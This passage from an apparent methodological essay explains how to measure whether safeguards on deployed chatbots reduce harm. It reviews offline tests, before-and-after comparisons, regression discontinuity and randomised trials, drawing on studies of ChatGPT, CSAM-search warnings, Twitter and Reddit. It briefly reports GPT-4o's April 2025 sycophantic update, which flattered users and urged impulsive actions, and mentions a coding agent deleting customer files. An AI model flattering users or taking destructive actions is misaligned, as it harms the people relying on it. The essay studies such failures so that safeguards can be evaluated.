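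Most participants in the trial reported acting on the model's advice, and more than 60% reported doing so even when it concerned serious decisions. This makes it more plausible that a dangerous reply would lead to harm. However, the trial relied on self-reports, and its participants were a cross-section of the public having a single short conversation, not people in a crisis.

### When the surrogate objection is weaker

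A defender of offline testing can reply that most of these trials are about capability. They show that a model that answers well may fail to help people, but it doesn't follow that a model that refuses dangerous requests fails to protect them. To benefit from a model's help, a person must ask well, recognise a good answer and carry it out. Blocking a dangerous answer interrupts that process without needing the user's cooperation.

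I think the reply is right about misuse, but it means that a safeguard that blocks dangerous answers cannot prevent more harm than those answers would have caused.

The Active Site trial ran the models without safety classifiers, so it gives a rough limit on how much a classifier could have reduced the novices' success rate. If AI raised that rate by at most about 7 percentage points, a perfect classifier could have lowered it by at most the same amount. A benchmark on which the classifier blocks 99% of dangerous questions doesn't measure this limit.

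The limit applies only to those people and those models, and laboratory conditions can understate what happens outside. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and could use it for the study only during sessions, whereas a determined person could practise for months or use software that someone else had built around the model. Newer models are also more capable, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be in reality, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the tasks were simplified. The manipulation and advice studies have a similar weakness, because a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may have much less influence than months of talking to a familiar one.

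The defender's best argument concerns cases where the model's output is itself the harm. If a chatbot shows one patient's medical record to another, the breach of privacy has already happened, whatever the second patient does next. The same is true when a coding agent deletes a customer's files. In these cases S and T are the same event, so there is no relationship between them to test with Prentice's criteria. A developer still has to show that the offline failure rate predicts the rate in production, but doesn't need a trial to link that rate to harm. Further consequences, such as blackmail with the leaked record, would need separate evidence.

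Manipulation is a disputed case. Akbulut and colleagues argue that it wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. On that view, the difference between 30.3% and 8.8% of replies is a difference in harm, even though people's opinions shifted about as often in both cases. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. To show that a safeguard reduced harm in that sense, a developer would need to measure its effect on people.

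## What can comparisons without randomisation show?

Measuring a safeguard's effect on real use requires comparing real use with the safeguard to real use without it. Developers often release a safeguard to everyone at once, so the easiest comparison is with the weeks before the release. OpenAI made that comparison for its October 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### The October update, before and after

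OpenAI tested the update offline on conversations with users who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable replies rose from 0.273 to 0.926, so failures fell by 90%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures in such conversations fell by 65%. The table also covers the other two kinds of conversation the update targeted.

| Kind of conversation | Offline failures, August model | Offline failures, October model | Fall offline | Fall in production |
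|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% | about 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

The two falls are roughly comparable, because both are measured against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August and the categories are similar.

The offline tests probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use. They are built around the old model's failures, so a new model of equal quality that makes different mistakes would score better on them.

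Both kinds of figure describe ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a later update improved safe responses by 50% in internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no production figure.

### What else could have changed

A failure rate measured before and after an intervention can fall because the users changed. Suppose that in August a detector flags 10,000 conversations, of which 4,000 are severe and 6,000 mild. The model fails in 10% of the severe ones and 1% of the mild ones, for a total of 460 failures. In October the detector again flags 10,000 conversations, but only 2,000 are severe. The model fails at the same rate in each group as before, which now gives 280 failures. The overall failure rate has fallen by 39% even though the model has not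 improved.

A news story about chatbots and mental illness could cause such a shift by prompting curious people to test ChatGPT with mild examples. The shift could also come from the start of the school year or from OpenAI adjusting its detector to catch subtler cases.

Researchers can check for some of these changes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that, over several weeks, a chatbot became less likely to probe further when users described distress or sought help. Before attributing this to the model, the researchers tested whether the mix of vulnerable users had changed. They found no detectable shift (p = 0.578), and the weekly differences were small. OpenAI could run the same check for the October update, or recalculate the October failure rate using August's mix of mild and severe conversations.

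The measurement can change as well. Sixteen days after OpenAI published its offline results, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two models. The August model's failure rate on emotional reliance was now 31.2% instead of 49.3%, a fall of 37%, although the model had not changed. On the test about intent to self-harm, the October report had shown failures falling from 12.6% to 6.7%, but the November scores showed no improvement, with both models failing 10.7% of the time. OpenAI had warned that its newest tests, including the one on emotional reliance, might change. It does not explain the differences, which could come from new prompts, a different grader or chance.

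Failure rates also change while a model is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason before they answer. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though the largest changes were between models. The researchers caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during these deployments, so the variation does not come only from users.

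Some of the variation is probably noise. The study's sample for GPT-5.1 contained about 200,000 conversations over four weeks. At 5.5 bad replies about self-harm per 100,000 conversations, a typical week would have about three, and chance alone could easily produce one or six.

This drift makes small before-and-after changes hard to interpret. A fall of 65% is a change by a factor of 2.9, which is large even compared with the changes between models. Only four of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by that factor or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

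Running two models over the same weeks avoids most of these problems. OpenAI did this in A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor to the October model. In offline tests, the new model's failure rate in mental-health conversations was 11.7%, about twice the October model's 5.6%. In the A/B tests, it did slightly better than the October model, but failures were so rare that OpenAI had little confidence in the difference.

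### Interrupted time series

When everyone has received a safeguard on the same day, analysts can still improve on two averages by using the whole series of measurements. In an interrupted time series, they fit an equation such as

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − t₀)·Dₜ + error,

where Yₜ is the rate of bad replies in week t, t₀ is the week of the release, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The trend before the release is b, the sudden jump at the release is c, and the change in trend afterwards is d. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the safeguard and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same moment.

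An existing trend can make a harmful change look helpful, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out. For example, bad replies might be falling by five a week, from 100 per 100,000 in week 1 to 75 in week 6. A safeguard is then released at the start of week 7, and the rate is 70 every week from week 7 to week 12. The average rate is 20% lower after the release, down from 87.5 to 70. But if the old trend had continued, the average after the release would have been 57.5, so the safeguard has apparently made things worse.

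Researchers can also use this design to study outcomes other than a model's replies. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used it to track the sentiment and topics of daily posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Such posts are closer to users' experience than graded replies are, but people who post in this forum are not typical ChatGPT users.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a safeguard on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. When people search Ahmia for terms linked to child sexual abuse material, it blocks the search and shows a warning with links to help, including an anonymous self-help programme. On 1 September 2025, new warnings replaced the old one. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% in the 70 days before the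 change to 15.67% in the 70 days after. The odds of a click doubled at the launch (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.31), with no sign of an upward trend beforehand.

That jump is good evidence that the launch changed what people did, but the time series alone cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of the page's layout, which changed on the same day. On every tenth day of the campaign, Ahmia chose at random among the messages, including a neutral one that only described the programme. The neutral message had a click rate of 12.17%, so about half of the total rise occurred without any persuasive wording. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute that half to the layout.

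The campaign had no detectable effect on the share of searches that triggered a warning (odds ratio 0.92, 0.75 to 1.13). The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from clicks, and the researchers did not measure whether people went on to use the programme.

### Switching a safeguard off again

A developer can also remove a safeguard and see whether the problem returns. This happened in the reThink project on the pornography site Pornhub. From February 2021, British users whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material saw a warning. On 11 March 2022 the project added a simple scripted chatbot that referred people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the British charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

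*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times up to August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the service's website and at least 68 calls or chats with its helpline. Even the helpline contacts are an imperfect measure of help-seeking, since some callers only wanted to get rid of the warning.

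The project switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023 but left the warning in place. The evaluators compared that month with July in the two previous years, which avoids seasonal differences.

| Month | Chatbot | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet launched | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | On | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Off | 0.088% |

The share was 20% lower in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, than in July 2021. By July 2023, when the chatbot was off, it had risen 9%. *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), the charity's own account, lists this rise among the project's main results. But the share was still 13% lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, and the chatbot was absent both times, so something else had probably reduced these searches. If that decline was steady, the share in July 2022 would have been about 0.094% without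 the chatbot, and the chatbot reduced it by about 15%, not 20%.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because the project changed the warning's text in May and June 2023, just before it switched the chatbot off. The evaluators' statistical tests also appear to treat each day as independent evidence, although neighbouring days tend to be alike, which would make the results look more certain than they are. When the evaluators compared the whole period before the chatbot with the weeks after its return, they found no significant difference. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, a modest effect on searches.

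The project's best-known figure is even weaker evidence. In 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user triggered only one, and Smith writes that one message was enough to make these people stop. But some would have searched only once anyway, and Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning existed. They also counted sessions rather than people, and they acknowledge that users may have moved to other sites.

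Without a control group, researchers can overestimate an intervention's effect by counting people who would have stopped anyway. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a small randomised experiment on 474 people who tried to visit a site offering "barely legal" pornography. Among those who saw a warning, 53% to 65% went no further. But a quarter of those who saw no warning also went no further, so the warnings stopped about 28% to 40% of the people who saw them.

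### Staggered releases

According to Smith, Pornhub showed its warning worldwide but the chatbot only in the UK. Searches in another country could therefore have indicated what would have happened in the UK without the chatbot. In this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, analysts subtract the change in a group without the safeguard from the change over the same period in the group that received it.

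Imagine that a developer releases a safeguard in Canada in March and in Australia in June.

| | Bad replies per 100,000, February | Bad replies per 100,000, April |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (safeguard from March) | 60 | 30 |
| Australia (no safeguard yet) | 40 | 30 |

The estimated effect is (30 − 60) − (30 − 40) = −20 per 100,000. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new grader or a worldwide news story, cancels out. Permanent differences between Canadians and Australians cancel too. The key assumption is "parallel trends", meaning that without the safeguard, Canada's rate would have changed by the same amount as Australia's.

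"As much" can mean by the same number or by the same proportion. If both rates would have fallen by ten replies per 100,000, Canada's would have reached 50, and the safeguard prevented 20. If both would have fallen by a quarter, Canada's would have reached 45, and the safeguard prevented 15. The data from these two months cannot show which is right. Data from several earlier months in which the two countries' rates moved together would help, but wouldn't guarantee that the pattern would have continued.

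The order in which countries receive the safeguard also matters. Suppose a developer releases it first in the country where failures have just surged. The surge might have subsided anyway, but the drop would be attributed to the safeguard. A developer can avoid this by setting the order in advance for reasons unrelated to recent failures, such as the time needed for translation.

*Deterring searches for child sexual abuse* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to evaluate a redesigned warning on Google Search. The new warning reduced further searches for abuse material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the existing one. People clicked on a help link 0.73% of the time. The result is more persuasive than reThink's 82% because it measures a change against the existing warning. Like reThink, though, it can't show whether people continued their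 searches elsewhere.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

Many safeguards act when a classifier's score passes a fixed cut-off. Researchers can compare what happens after messages that score just above and just below the cut-off, without relying on differences between times or places. This is called a regression discontinuity design. If the cut-off is 0.8, a message that scores 0.801 is probably much like one that scores 0.799, but only the higher-scoring message triggers the safeguard.

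Suppose a chatbot scores each message for suicide risk and is designed to show a crisis notice at 0.80 or above, but other systems sometimes show the notice below the cut-off or suppress it above. For each user, researchers take the first message that scores close to 0.80 and record whether the user sends another high-risk message within a week.

| Score | Users | Saw the notice | Sent another high-risk message |
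|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 10% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 10,000 | 90% | 16.8% |

1. The outcome is 3.2 points lower above the cut-off.
2. Users with higher scores are at somewhat greater risk even without a notice. If risk rises by half a point for each 0.01 of score, the upper group would have been one point higher, because its average score is 0.02 higher. The real drop at the cut-off is therefore 4.2 points. In practice, researchers fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at 0.80.
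3. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of seeing the notice by only 80 points, not 100. Dividing 4.2 by 0.8 gives an effect of about 5.3 points for the users whose notice depended on which side they fell.

A narrower band of scores makes the two groups more alike but leaves fewer users to compare.

The design assumes that users just above and below the cut-off are alike apart from the safeguard. This assumption fails if people can control their scores precisely, for instance by rewording a message until it gets through. It also fails if the same cut-off triggers something else. If a score of 0.80 brings up a crisis notice and also transfers the user to a more careful model, the estimate is of their combined effect.

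The result applies only near the cut-off. Suppose 200,000 users a month see the notice, of whom 10,000 score close to 0.80. If the notice lowers the outcome by 5.3 points for those 10,000 but by only one point for the other 190,000, who are in more serious danger, the average effect is 1.2 points. A company that announced a 5.3-point reduction would overstate the benefit more than fourfold. It also could not tell from these data what would happen if it lowered the cut-off to 0.60 and showed the notice to many people who were in no danger.

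*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the design to 412 million comments that US adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from anyone using the default settings if its score was above one cut-off. If the score was above a higher cut-off, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it.

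Users just below the deletion cut-off had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week. For users with no recent violations, deletion lowered that number by 0.117 (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151), or about half. Deletion also reduced the number of comments they posted that week by 4.6, compared with an average of 13 just below the cut-off. After four weeks, the reduction in violations remained, but the total number of comments was no longer detectably lower. This suggests that users kept commenting but broke the rules less.

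In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also led to 0.88 fewer violations by other people. There was no detectable effect in longer threads, where fewer people may have seen the comment.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its writer's behaviour. For people with no recent violations, the estimated effect over the following week was 0.007 more violations, with an interval from 0.011 fewer to 0.026 more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding could still have an effect at a different cut-off, and that it protects people who would otherwise have read the comment. The estimate for deletion is relative to hiding, because Facebook was already hiding comments that scored just below the deletion cut-off.

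The study's outcome measure counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so someone who responded to a deletion by phrasing threats more subtly would seem to have improved. This weakness would also affect a study of chatbots.

### Safeguards that people choose

None of these designs suits a safeguard that users switch on for themselves at different times, such as a setting that blocks conversations about self-harm. Researchers can instead use target trial emulation, which brought the nurses' data closer to the hormone trial. They would compare each user who switched the setting on with similar users who could have done so that day but did not. As with the nurses, the comparison could mislead if something unrecorded influenced the choice. For example, people may switch the setting on because they feel themselves getting worse, which a chatbot's logs may not record.

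### When such evidence is convincing

A large effect is easier to believe because only a large change in something else could produce the same result. In the example of mild and severe conversations, the severe share would have to fall from 40% to about 7% to cut the failure rate by 65% without any change to the model. ChatGPT's users are unlikely to have changed that much in two months. But a new detector or grading guide could lower the measured rate that much immediately, and OpenAI says that even small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures for these rare conversations.

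The October update therefore probably improved ChatGPT's replies, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having one grader score replies from both periods and by publishing the weekly rates, which would show whether the fall came suddenly on 3 October. It could also report a rate that the update should not have changed much, such as the rate of made-up answers, which was 0.49 before the update and 0.52 after on an offline quiz of factual questions. If that rate had halved in production, the likely explanation would be a change in users or grading, and the 65% figure would be suspect too.

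A result with a smaller effect can be more credible if the rule for assigning the intervention is known. The Facebook result is more credible than reThink's because the researchers knew why one comment crossed the deletion cut-off and a nearly identical one did not. The reThink result depends on the assumption that little else changed between one July and the next.

When the developer does not define or grade an outcome, the way it is measured is also less likely to change over time. For example, a hospital's count of overdoses doesn't change when a chatbot company revises its grading guide. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that in the Google study, traffic to helplines rose in five countries after the new warning appeared. This supports the result from Google's own logs, because the two measures are unlikely to share errors.

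Many safeguards offer none of these advantages. If a change in training reaches every user in the same week and lowers the rate of suicide attempts by a tenth over six months, researchers would have no cut-off, no untreated country for comparison and no sudden change in the rate. An ordinary shift in who uses the product could hide the benefit or be mistaken for one.

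## How would a randomised trial of a safeguard be run?

In April 2025, OpenAI gave an updated version of GPT-4o to a small, randomly chosen group of ChatGPT users. They seemed to like it, and the company released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the new version was much more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

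OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company missed the problem. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. None of these shows whether a model flatters people, and people may well prefer flattery. OpenAI had also started training on the thumbs ratings, so it judged the update partly by a measure the training had aimed to improve. The offline tests looked good too, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

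Randomisation made the comparison fair, but the test measured which version users liked, when the important question was how the model treated them. OpenAI could have caught the problem by also grading a sample of replies from each group for sycophancy.

*SAGE* (2026) describes how the developers of a mental-health chatbot randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot's instructions. They judged each version by how many users came back the next day, and they also graded the replies for safety violations and sycophancy. One version, designed to make the chatbot briefer, kept enough users but was about five times as sycophantic as the version it was tested against, so they rejected it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more common arrangement, in which the developers of another chatbot A/B tested every model update and treated user engagement as the main sign of success.

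None of these tests randomly assigned a safeguard. There appears to be no published randomised trial of whether adding a safeguard to a deployed language model reduces harm to its users. *Safety Nudges* (2026) field-tested a tool that warns people about overconfident or manipulative replies, but with 45 chatbot users, far too few to detect an effect on harm. Luettgau and colleagues' trial, which varied GPT-4o's safety instructions, used recruited volunteers rather than a product's ordinary users. The most useful precedents come from social media and suicide prevention.

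### What to randomise

A developer could randomly turn the safeguard on or off for each message, conversation, user or organisation. Randomising messages yields the most data, but one reply affects the next. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated mental-health conversations in which researchers replaced one worrying chatbot reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. A trial that randomised messages would therefore underestimate the safeguard's effect, because replies without it would benefit from earlier replies with it.

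Randomising conversations has the same weakness if the chatbot can draw on earlier ones, and users remember them in any case. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people type depends on how the model has answered them before. For most safeguards, it is therefore best to randomise by user.

Twitter randomised users when it tested a prompt meant to reduce offensive replies. When someone was about to post a reply that a classifier rated as offensive, the prompt let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial with 219,052 users. Twitter assigned each user to a group when they first wrote a reply that qualified for the prompt. The classifier ran in both groups, so the researchers knew which replies in the control group would have triggered it. The comparison therefore excluded the millions of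 users whom the prompt could not affect.

Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. Without a control group, Twitter might have concluded that the prompt worked 31% of the time, because users cancelled 9% of the replies that triggered a prompt and revised another 22%. One reason for the difference between the two figures is that most revisions left the reply just as offensive. Another is that most offensive replies never triggered a prompt, partly because Twitter showed each person at most two a day. The total number of replies did not fall detectably, so the prompt had not simply driven people away.

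When a safeguard acts on a whole group at once, the group is the natural unit to randomise. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a trial on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. Everyone in a discussion can see a notice at the top of it, so Matias and the forum's moderators randomised 2,190 discussions over 29 days. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as abuse, jokes and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators as 1,200.

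The notice raised the share of newcomers' comments that followed the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. Matias warns that the number of rule-breaking comments may therefore have risen, and a rough calculation suggests that it did. Without the notice, moderators would remove about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments. With the notice, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 39% of them, or 66.

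A chatbot safeguard could have the same effect if it made each conversation about suicide safer but led people to have many more of them. Harm per conversation could fall while total harm rose. Researchers can detect such a rise by counting harm per assigned user. The Reddit trial could not do this because Matias's software recorded only the people who commented. For the same reason, it could not show whether the notice changed how newcomers behaved or which newcomers took part.

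Neither trial shows that such messages work in general. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. This may be because they appeared when people entered the site, whereas Twitter's prompt, which did have an effect, appeared just before someone posted an offensive reply.

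Randomising whole organisations makes sense for tools that colleagues share, such as a coding agent, because it limits interference between people with and without the safeguard. However, it requires many more participants than randomising individuals.

### The comparison group

A developer deciding whether to adopt a new safeguard needs to compare it with the existing one, because that is what users will have otherwise. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) made this kind of comparison on Koko, a peer-support app that Morris co-founded. When a classifier (sometimes with human moderators) judged that a user's post signalled a crisis, the app showed the user a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, the app then asked how likely the user was to try them and offered reluctant users short answers to common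 worries, such as that a call would bring the police. Among users who answered a follow-up question, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group. This difference is the effect of the extra step. It doesn't show whether the list itself helps anyone, because both groups saw it.

Koko assigned all 39,450 new users to a group when they signed up, and later identified the 1,580 whose posts signalled a crisis. This order did not bias the comparison because the two versions of the app were identical until a post was flagged. As expected, the flagged share was almost the same in both groups, at 4.0% and 4.1%. But if a safeguard made the chatbot warmer from the first message, more people with mild troubles might confide in it. The flagged users in the safeguard group would then be at lower risk on average, and the safeguard would seem to protect them even if it had no protective effect.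 Twitter's method of determining eligibility before assigning groups rules this out.

The two groups should differ only in the safeguard. The search engine Ahmia, for example, changed its page layout on the same day as its wording, so a trial of the new wording would show both groups the new layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching interfaces like this.

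It also recommends pinning the model, which means keeping the same version throughout the trial. This is hard for six months when companies replace their models more often than that. The alternative is to give both groups every update on the same day. The safeguard is still the only difference between them, but the result is an average over several versions of the model.

### Choosing and measuring the outcome

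Under the 33 guidelines, researchers should name a single primary outcome before the trial begins. Otherwise, they can pick whichever result looks best. If they test a useless safeguard on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 0.05 significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will falsely show an effect.

A Dutch trial inspired by Koko's shows how much a trial's conclusion can depend on the choice of primary outcome. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken a self-test for suicidal thoughts on a helpline's website. They randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of calling to get either a message that addressed their reason for not calling or the usual advice. People who got the tailored message were more satisfied and said they were more likely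 to contact the helpline later. But the primary outcome was whether they clicked on the link to the helpline, and 33.1% of them did, compared with 35.7% of the control group, so the trial found no benefit. Had the researchers chosen satisfaction instead, they could have reported a success, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. More than a third of the participants dropped out, which weakens the evidence on every outcome.

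Whoever judges the outcome should not know which group a user belongs to. In the Reddit trial, moderators decided which comments broke the rules, and they might have been stricter in discussions where the rules were posted. They changed their own view of the forum to hide which discussions had the notice. The guidelines suggest that human graders reach an agreement score of at least 0.70 on a measure such as the intraclass correlation. The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians could fall short of that standard, because raw agreement includes cases where two people agree by chance.

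The grader should also be independent of the safeguard. Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies. In 18 of a sample of 100 edited replies, users had merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. That might lower the classifier's score without making the reply less offensive. When people judged a larger sample of edited replies, they found only 34% inoffensive.

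A trial that measures harm to users has to track what happens to them outside the product. Koko sent its users a follow-up question, which they typically answered about 11 hours after seeing the list. Only 41.3% replied, and those who didn't were somewhat more likely to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%, P = 0.06). Official records avoid this problem. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that used them to follow 18,882 American outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care or to the offer of one of two programmes, delivered mostly through online messages, then checked health and death records for self-harm over 18 months.

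One programme taught four skills, such as paced breathing, from a therapy that reduces repeated self-harm when therapists deliver it in full. Of the patients offered this training, 3.92% harmed themselves, compared with 3.27% in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). The other programme, which gave patients outreach and help with their care, had no detectable effect. Graders would probably give high marks to a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises to suicidal users, but this trial is a reason to check whether it helps those users.

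### Keeping people in their assigned groups

Some people in a trial will not do what their group is assigned to do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, when they asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319, the control group, to abstain for one day, so that both groups would have similar expectations and reasons to stay in the study. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and checked whether participants were still using ChatGPT on any device. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028).

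In the 14-day group, 19% of the people who finished the study had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain. Zhao and colleagues compared everyone by assigned group, whether or not they had abstained, because the people who gave in may have been the loneliest. Excluding them could have made the 14-day group look less lonely even if abstaining had no effect. This comparison gives the effect of being told to abstain, which is usually smaller than the effect of abstaining. For a safeguard, the effect of offering it is often more useful to know, since a developer can offer users a crisis line but can't make them call.

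Analysing participants by their assigned group does not correct for missing data. In the 14-day group, 14% of participants dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because the bonus for full compliance was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the control group. If the least lonely control participants were the ones who left, abstaining would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for the variables they had recorded.

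Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some of the difference may reflect what they thought the researchers hoped to find. The registered plan was to compare the first and last surveys, but the published analysis used all the surveys. The researchers report that the planned approach gave similar estimates.

Even in a well-run trial, randomisation does not protect every comparison from bias. Katsaros and colleagues found that 2.9% of the responses other people sent to replies from Twitter's prompt group were offensive, against 3.1% for the control group. They concluded that the prompt had improved the conversation. But users in the prompt group had cancelled some of their replies. If those were the ones most likely to provoke offensive responses, the percentage would have fallen even if people reacted to the remaining replies exactly as they would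 have without the prompt.

### How strict should the test be?

The guidelines propose that new claims about the effects of AI should meet a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, the loneliness result (p = 0.028) is only suggestive.

The reason to use a stricter significance level is that it produces fewer false positives. Suppose developers test 1,000 safeguards, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. They will find 80 of the safeguards that work. At the usual 0.05 level, about 23 of the 900 useless ones will also appear beneficial by chance, so 22% of the apparent successes will be false. At 0.005, only about two useless ones will appear beneficial, and the share of false successes will fall to 3%.

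One objection to the stricter level is the cost of recruiting about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detection. Another is that wrongly rejecting a safeguard also does damage, especially if it is cheap and might save lives. The guidelines partly address both objections by treating the p-value as a matter of degree and permitting a looser level for registered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. Almost any trial on a major chatbot would qualify, so the rule would mostly restrict small academic studies. According to the framework, nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

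The stricter level of p < 0.005 makes sense for a public claim that a safeguard works, but a developer shouldn't wait for it before withdrawing a safeguard that shows signs of hurting people.

### Other ways to randomise

A short trial before release can miss effects that build up or wear off. Twitter users cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw the prompt, but a smaller share each time after that. A developer can measure long-term effects with a holdout, for example by releasing the safeguard to 98% of users and keeping a random 2% on the earlier version for six months. This suits a company that has already decided to release but wants to know whether the benefit lasts.

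If everyone must eventually get the safeguard, the developer can randomise the order in which they get it. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. In an invented example, three groups of schools use a chatbot, and pupils' reports of distress fall as the exam season ends. The table gives the reports per 10,000 pupils, with an asterisk where the safeguard is on.

| | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
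| Group A | 50 | 35* | 25* | 15* |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 25* | 15* |
| Group C | 50 | 40 | 30 | 15* |

Within May and within June, schools with the safeguard had five fewer reports than schools without it, which is the true effect. July can't be used for this comparison because every school had the safeguard by then. The overall averages are 21.7 with the safeguard and 43.3 without it, but this halving overstates the effect because most of the figures with an asterisk come from later months, when distress was falling anyway.

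A trial can switch a safeguard on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days. This design suits safeguards that work immediately and have no lasting effects. For example, a monitor might pause a coding agent's risky actions until a human reviewer approves them. If only half of the agents had the monitor, the reviewers would have half as much work as after a full release and might decide faster and better. Switching the monitor on for all agents on some days gives reviewers a realistic workload. The design works poorly when people learn from what happened on earlier days. Researchers sometimes discard data from the start of each period to let old habits fade, but *When Both Sides Adapt* warns that this can make the effects of users' adaptation larger.

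If people choose a setting for themselves, such as one that blocks conversations about self-harm, researchers can randomise who is invited to switch it on. The trial of breathing and other skills worked this way. Under its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, patients assigned to a programme could decline it, and researchers did not contact the usual-care group. Only 39% of those offered the skills training took an active part.

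Suppose 30% of invited users switch on the setting, compared with 5% of the others, and 3.8% of the invited group later harm themselves, compared with 4.0% of the others. The invitation lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Dividing by the 25-point difference in uptake gives a reduction of 0.8 points for the people who switched the setting on because of the invitation. The division is valid only if the invitation affects self-harm solely by getting people to switch on the setting, which is doubtful for a message that mentions self-harm.

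Products usually have several safeguards, and a factorial trial can separate their effects by randomising each one independently. The next table shows invented rates of harmful replies per million.

| | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 50 |
| Retrained model | 60 | 45 |

Used alone, the classifier prevents 50 harmful replies and retraining prevents 40. Together they prevent 55, not 90, because they mostly prevent the same replies. A company that has already retrained its model would prevent only 15 more by adding the classifier.

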